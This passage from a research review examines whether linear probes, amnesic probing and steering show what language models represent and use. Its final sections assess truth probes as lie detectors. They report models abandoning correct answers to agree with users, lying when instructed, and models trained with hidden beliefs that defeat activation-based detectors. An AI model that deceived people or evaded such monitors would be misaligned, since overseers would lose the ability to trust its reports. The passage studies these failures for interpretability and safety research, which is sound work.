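$$\log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{C_i \in C} \log p(C_i \mid E)$$

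averaged over several phrasings. This uses the same kind of conditional probability as COMPS, but with the creature held fixed and the property varied. The model has never seen $E$ with any of the properties, so memory of a particular sentence can't explain a positive result.

The models gave $P$ a clearly higher probability than the control properties. The difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, so that nothing marked the two creatures as relatives. A model can therefore learn to expect a property of a creature because the creature resembles others that have it, even if no sentence in its training text connects the creature to the property. With the same amount of new text, this effect was weaker in larger models, which also memorised the individual facts faster. So a larger model's better score on COMPS might come from remembering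 more facts rather than from better inference.

The result weakens the objection that minimal pairs only test memory. It also offers an explanation for the problem with bear and bottle. A model may give "can breathe" a high probability after "A bear" because bears share so much with other animals that breathe, even if the text never mentions a bear breathing. The same mechanism would raise the probability of "can fly" after "A penguin", because penguins share a great deal with birds that fly. Sobotka and colleagues' family tree had no exceptions, so their experiment can't show how much contrary evidence it takes for a model to stop treating penguins like other birds.

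## Does a successful probe show that the model represents or uses the property?

Suppose a probe for "can fly" does well on new concepts and even gets penguins and ostriches right. This result directly supports only the claim that flying is decodable from the model's vectors. The claim that the model represents flying is stronger, because it means that something in the vectors stands for flying. The claim that the model uses this information when it completes a sentence about penguins also needs more evidence, because a model may carry information that plays no part in its output.

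### Information that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could still find a property after they had made it useless for the model's task. They trained several older kinds of neural network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and probed their sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in the past and present tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

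These are the probe's accuracies for one of the networks, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two versions of the network had training sets of the same size.

| probed property | property varied in training | property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
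| number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 percent, and again it hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues got the same result with an artificial task that used no real words. A network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell which strings contained a c far better than chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. The effect was weaker in networks with smaller vectors. They conclude that a probe shows only that "some property correlated with a linguistic property of interest is encoded", and suspect that it can't identify which one.

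This applies only partly to large language models. The researchers could make tense irrelevant because judging whether two sentences contradict each other is a narrow task. Predicting the next word of any text is a much broader task, and knowing whether something flies, breathes or has a tail must sometimes help. A language model therefore probably uses much of what a probe can find, but perhaps not at the layer or in the sentences a researcher is studying.

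Belinkov traces the problem to the fact that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the probe's score never involves the task the model was built for. He thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that probes with good controls can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Probes can also help someone choose vectors for a further task, where it doesn't matter whether the original model used the information. He cites some evidence that ease of extraction is also related to the model's own predictions. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that models tend to make predictions consistent with a property when it is easy to extract, as measured by a short description length. But he recommends interventions for finding out what a model uses.

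### What it takes to represent something

On some philosophical theories, a state represents something at least partly because it carries information about it, in the way that smoke carries information about fire or a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that these theories explain why probes are relevant to whether language models represent the world. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a small model of the board game Othello.

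Most philosophers ask for more than information. Yetman discusses an account by Harding, published in 2023 and written with language models in mind. On this account, the vector that a model computes during a task represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. The vector carries information about the property.
2. The model uses that information to perform the task.
3. The vector can misrepresent the property, for example by indicating that a penguin can fly.

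Yetman accepts close relatives of the first two criteria but rejects the third. Harding includes it so that representation can explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system succeed. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast gives mostly false alarms, but it still wakes people when the house is on fire.

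A vector that distinguishes birds from other things also carries information about flying, because most birds fly, so correlated properties are not a problem for the information criterion. They do make it harder to tell what the model uses the vector for. A model that relies on it to complete "The robin spread its wings and" might be using it as a sign of being a bird or as a sign of flying. Testing the model on penguins could help to settle which. If the vector leads the model to write about penguins as though they flew, the model is treating it as a sign of flying, and the vector misrepresents penguins. If the model relies on it only for things that are also true of penguins, such as having feathers, the vector more plausibly represents being a bird.

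No concept in the norms has only one of the two properties of breathing and being an animal. A vector that wrongly places a kettle among the animals therefore also wrongly places it among the things that breathe, so the errors are the same for both properties. The use criterion can still separate them, because completing a sentence about breathing is a different task from completing one about what counts as an animal, but testing for use requires an intervention.

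### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to make a model forget a property and see whether its performance suffers. Their method uses the probe itself to find what to remove:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its weights $w$.
2. Remove from every vector $h$ the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

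3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

They applied this to BERT's final vectors, from which BERT predicts the word at each position. Removing any direction might hurt BERT's predictions, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was very high before anything was removed because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

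| removed property | probe accuracy | directions removed | original | after random removal | after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
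| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can detect where phrases start with 85 percent accuracy, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information. So being able to decode a property from this layer doesn't imply that BERT uses it there. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of the property was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to establish much. The result depends on the set-up, however. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than removing random directions did.

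The largest drop in the table is the least informative, because it came from removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and removing random directions does nearly as much harm. The results for the twelve parts of speech are much better evidence that the model uses the property, because removing it caused a drop of 32 points, while removing random directions caused a drop of only 4.

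Elazar and colleagues knew that they might also be removing correlated properties. As a check, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. For the twelve parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97 percent, which was higher than before the removal because of the extra training. They took the recovery as evidence that the property could account for the damage. But labels for a property also supply the information it shares with correlated properties. A researcher who removed "can breathe" and then gave the model the correct labels for breathing would also have given it information about which things are animals.

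### Why forgetting goes wrong

Kumar and colleagues say their results undermine amnesic probing. They prove that a probe may give weight to a correlated feature even when the right feature is enough to predict the property. Removing the probe's direction, as amnesic probing does, then alters the correlated feature too.

The four made-up concepts from the discussion of the lemma show how. The maximum-margin probe for flying gives equal weight to the flying feature $z_p$ and the bird feature $z_m$. Removing its direction turns $(z_p, z_m)$ into

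$$\left(\frac{z_p - z_m}{2},\; \frac{z_m - z_p}{2}\right)$$

| | flying, before | bird, before | flying, after | bird, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| butterfly | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| table | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| penguin | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A model that uses only the bird feature can tell a robin (1) from a table (−1) before the removal. Afterwards both are at 0, so the model's predictions get worse, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using information about flying. The removal is also incomplete, because the flying feature still separates the butterfly from the penguin. A second round would remove the one remaining direction and put all four concepts at 0.

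Theorem 3.2 of the paper states this in general form, under the same assumptions as the lemma. If the probe uses both kinds of feature, the first removal mixes them, and later removals can't undo the mixing. If it uses only the correlated feature, the first removal damages that feature and leaves the tested one intact. Each further step normally shortens the vectors, and enough steps can destroy all the information in them. As the correlation grew in experiments on four datasets, the method removed more of the features the model needed, until the model performed no better than chance.

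A drop in performance after removing a property is ambiguous, since the procedure may also have removed a correlated property. The absence of a drop is better evidence. If performance doesn't drop even when the procedure removes too much, the model probably wasn't relying on the property at that point, unless it was using a nonlinear trace that linear probes miss. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about suppressing a property during training.

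Amnesic probing for breathing is the same intervention as amnesic probing for being an animal, but a researcher can measure its effect on two different outputs. The researcher could test whether the model still gives "can breathe" a higher probability after "A bear" than after "A bottle", and then run the same test with "is an animal". If only one of these preferences disappeared, the model would be using the removed directions for that property and not for the other, which no probe score could reveal.

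### Changing one property and moving others

Researchers can also push a vector towards a property, which they call steering. In an early example described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used it to adjust a language model's vectors. The model did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, while its general performance changed little. This is good evidence that the probe had found something the model uses, because a change along an unrelated direction would probably not have improved agreement in particular.

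Other steering experiments have been less selective. Mueller and colleagues used their generated sentences again, but steered with sparse autoencoders instead of probes. For each property, they picked the feature most correlated with it, set that feature to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every property. They expected selective effects because most features had seemed to respond to only one property.

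Steering increased the intended property but often changed several others. One measure of this is the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on unrelated properties. With one common type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, this ratio averaged 0.25, even though the correlation in the training data was only 0.1. For a feature with that ratio, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy", so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one.

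Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Each feature affected several properties on its own. So even if a feature correlates cleanly with one property, steering it may still change others. These side effects were measured with probes, though, so some of them may come from the probes themselves.

### Tracing what feeds the probe and what feeds the output

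In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of a model that produce a probe's score with the parts that produce the model's next word. They replaced some of the model's internal computations with a network of sparse features that approximates them, so they could trace how much each feature contributes to a later result. For each input, they traced one graph of contributions to the probe's score and another of contributions to the next word. They then removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both.

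The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B with probes for toxic language and for truth. "Changed" is the share of inputs for which the model's most likely next word changed.

| features removed | toxicity score | changed | truth score | changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | | 41.9 | |
| only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
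| in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying depend on separate mechanisms. For toxicity, more than half of the probe's score came from features whose removal left the next word unchanged. The probe was therefore decoding information that the model did not use to choose the next word, though that information could still affect later words.

The general conclusion is too strong, though. The procedure selects features that are missing from the next word's graph, which partly guarantees that removing them has little effect on the next word. The features that appear in both graphs matter a lot, and for truth they account for nearly all of the probe's score. In the second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truth didn't lower the truth score. It is fairer to say that a probe reads some information that the model uses for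 its next word and some that it doesn't.

The tracing also shows what some probes respond to. For sentiment in film reviews, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 cases and about equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment. One of the main features behind the truth probe responds to names of cities and countries, which fits a dataset of sentences like "The capital of France is Berlin". Tracing can reveal such correlated properties even when nobody thought to label them.

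### Causal evidence on property inheritance

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the intervention closest to everyday concepts. They told models that birds are daxable and asked whether robins are too. They guessed that a model answers by computing whether the second noun is a kind of the first, and they searched its vectors for the part that encodes this result.

Their method learns which part of the vector to swap between two questions. Suppose the model is answering a question about birds and orchids, and the researchers copy in that part of the vector from a question about birds and robins. If the part holds the result "is a kind of", the answer should change from "no" to "yes". They trained the method on 3,000 questions, then measured how often swaps on new questions produced the predicted answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the right place to swap was around the last part of the second noun, in layers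 10 to 20, and the answer matched the prediction 85 percent of the time.

The figure fell to 67 percent on questions where category and similarity predict different answers, such as those about an atypical member of the category or a similar-looking outsider. The other three models fell from 80–83 percent to 63–65 percent. With a different measure of similarity, the drop was only 3 to 5 points, so the size of the effect depends on how similarity is measured.

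When the researchers trained the method only on questions where category and similarity agreed, it tended to pick out similarity. Correlated properties are therefore a problem for causal experiments as well as for probes. An intervention shows that some part of a vector affects the answer, but identifying what that part represents still requires cases in which the candidate properties disagree.

Even so, the experiment, unlike any probe score, supports the claim that a model uses an identifiable part of its vectors to answer questions about inherited properties. That part carries a good deal of information about category membership, mixed with information about similarity.

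### Probes for truth

The same problems affect probes that researchers hope to use as lie detectors. True statements differ from false ones in many ways besides being true. For example, they tend to be more familiar and to contain words that often occur together.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two methods and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a classifier on labelled statements, and is the kind of probe that did well on ordinary statements but failed on negated ones. The method by Burns and colleagues needs no labels, and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. According to a short version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the tests used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

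Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. The method without labels, for example, requires a statement and its negation to get opposite verdicts. People who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation, so a probe that tracks what is widely believed would meet this requirement about as well as one that tracks truth.

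*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains why probes fail on negated statements and shows when this failure goes away. The probes were trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." In a dataset of such sentences, the true ones are exactly those that pair a city with its own country. Negation separates truth from matching, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but contains a mismatched pair.

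In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Middle-layer probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well. So a probe can still learn the right property when another property fits the training labels equally well. Which one it learns depends on which is more prominent in the vectors at that layer, and its score on ordinary sentences doesn't show which one it learned.

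The probes from later layers generalised surprisingly far. A probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on three kinds of sentence about cities. It can't have done this by matching place names, because the sums contain none. It might have picked up a general signal for text that continues as expected, but the result is still evidence in its favour.

A truth probe can fail on statements harder than those it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, it did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.57). A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the truth of those claims was decodable, but along a different direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences also led the probe to learn a direction almost unrelated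 to the one learned without the question.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports similar sensitivity across several probing methods, model families and datasets. Superficial changes in how a statement was presented made its truth harder to decode, even in models that usually answered such questions correctly. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, where simple linear probes can find them. Some of the early failures may therefore be due more to the limits of 2023 models than to probing itself.

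### Do truth probes work on lies?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, so its success can't rest on a quirk of one type. But a model wrote most of the statements, so they may share some less obvious clue.

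These probes did poorly on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55 on each. In one, a user claimed to be an expert and stated an answer, and the model gave up its own answer to agree. In the other, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instructions and counted as the lie. The score on this second test doesn't fit a probe that tracked literal truth, which should score near 0 because the labels are reversed, or one that tracked whether the model was doing as expected, which should score near 1.

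A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, so one direction can separate true from false in every domain tested. Ying and colleagues take this to show that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. But a linear probe on vectors with 8,192 numbers could also do this by adding up several narrower signals, as they note themselves. They also warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe.

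*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested that danger on models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, four kinds of lie detector did better on more capable models when the lies came from prompts. On the 13 models with trained-in hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

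Probes can read these truth directions, but it is less clear that models use them. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one of the same kind. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The direction for agreeing with the user lowered it even more. These effects are small and were measured only on factual questions, so they don't rule out a role for the general direction elsewhere. One explanation the researchers offer is that the general direction is a blend of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence what the model says. If so, a probe could monitor truth across many subjects by reading a direction that doesn't influence the model's answers.
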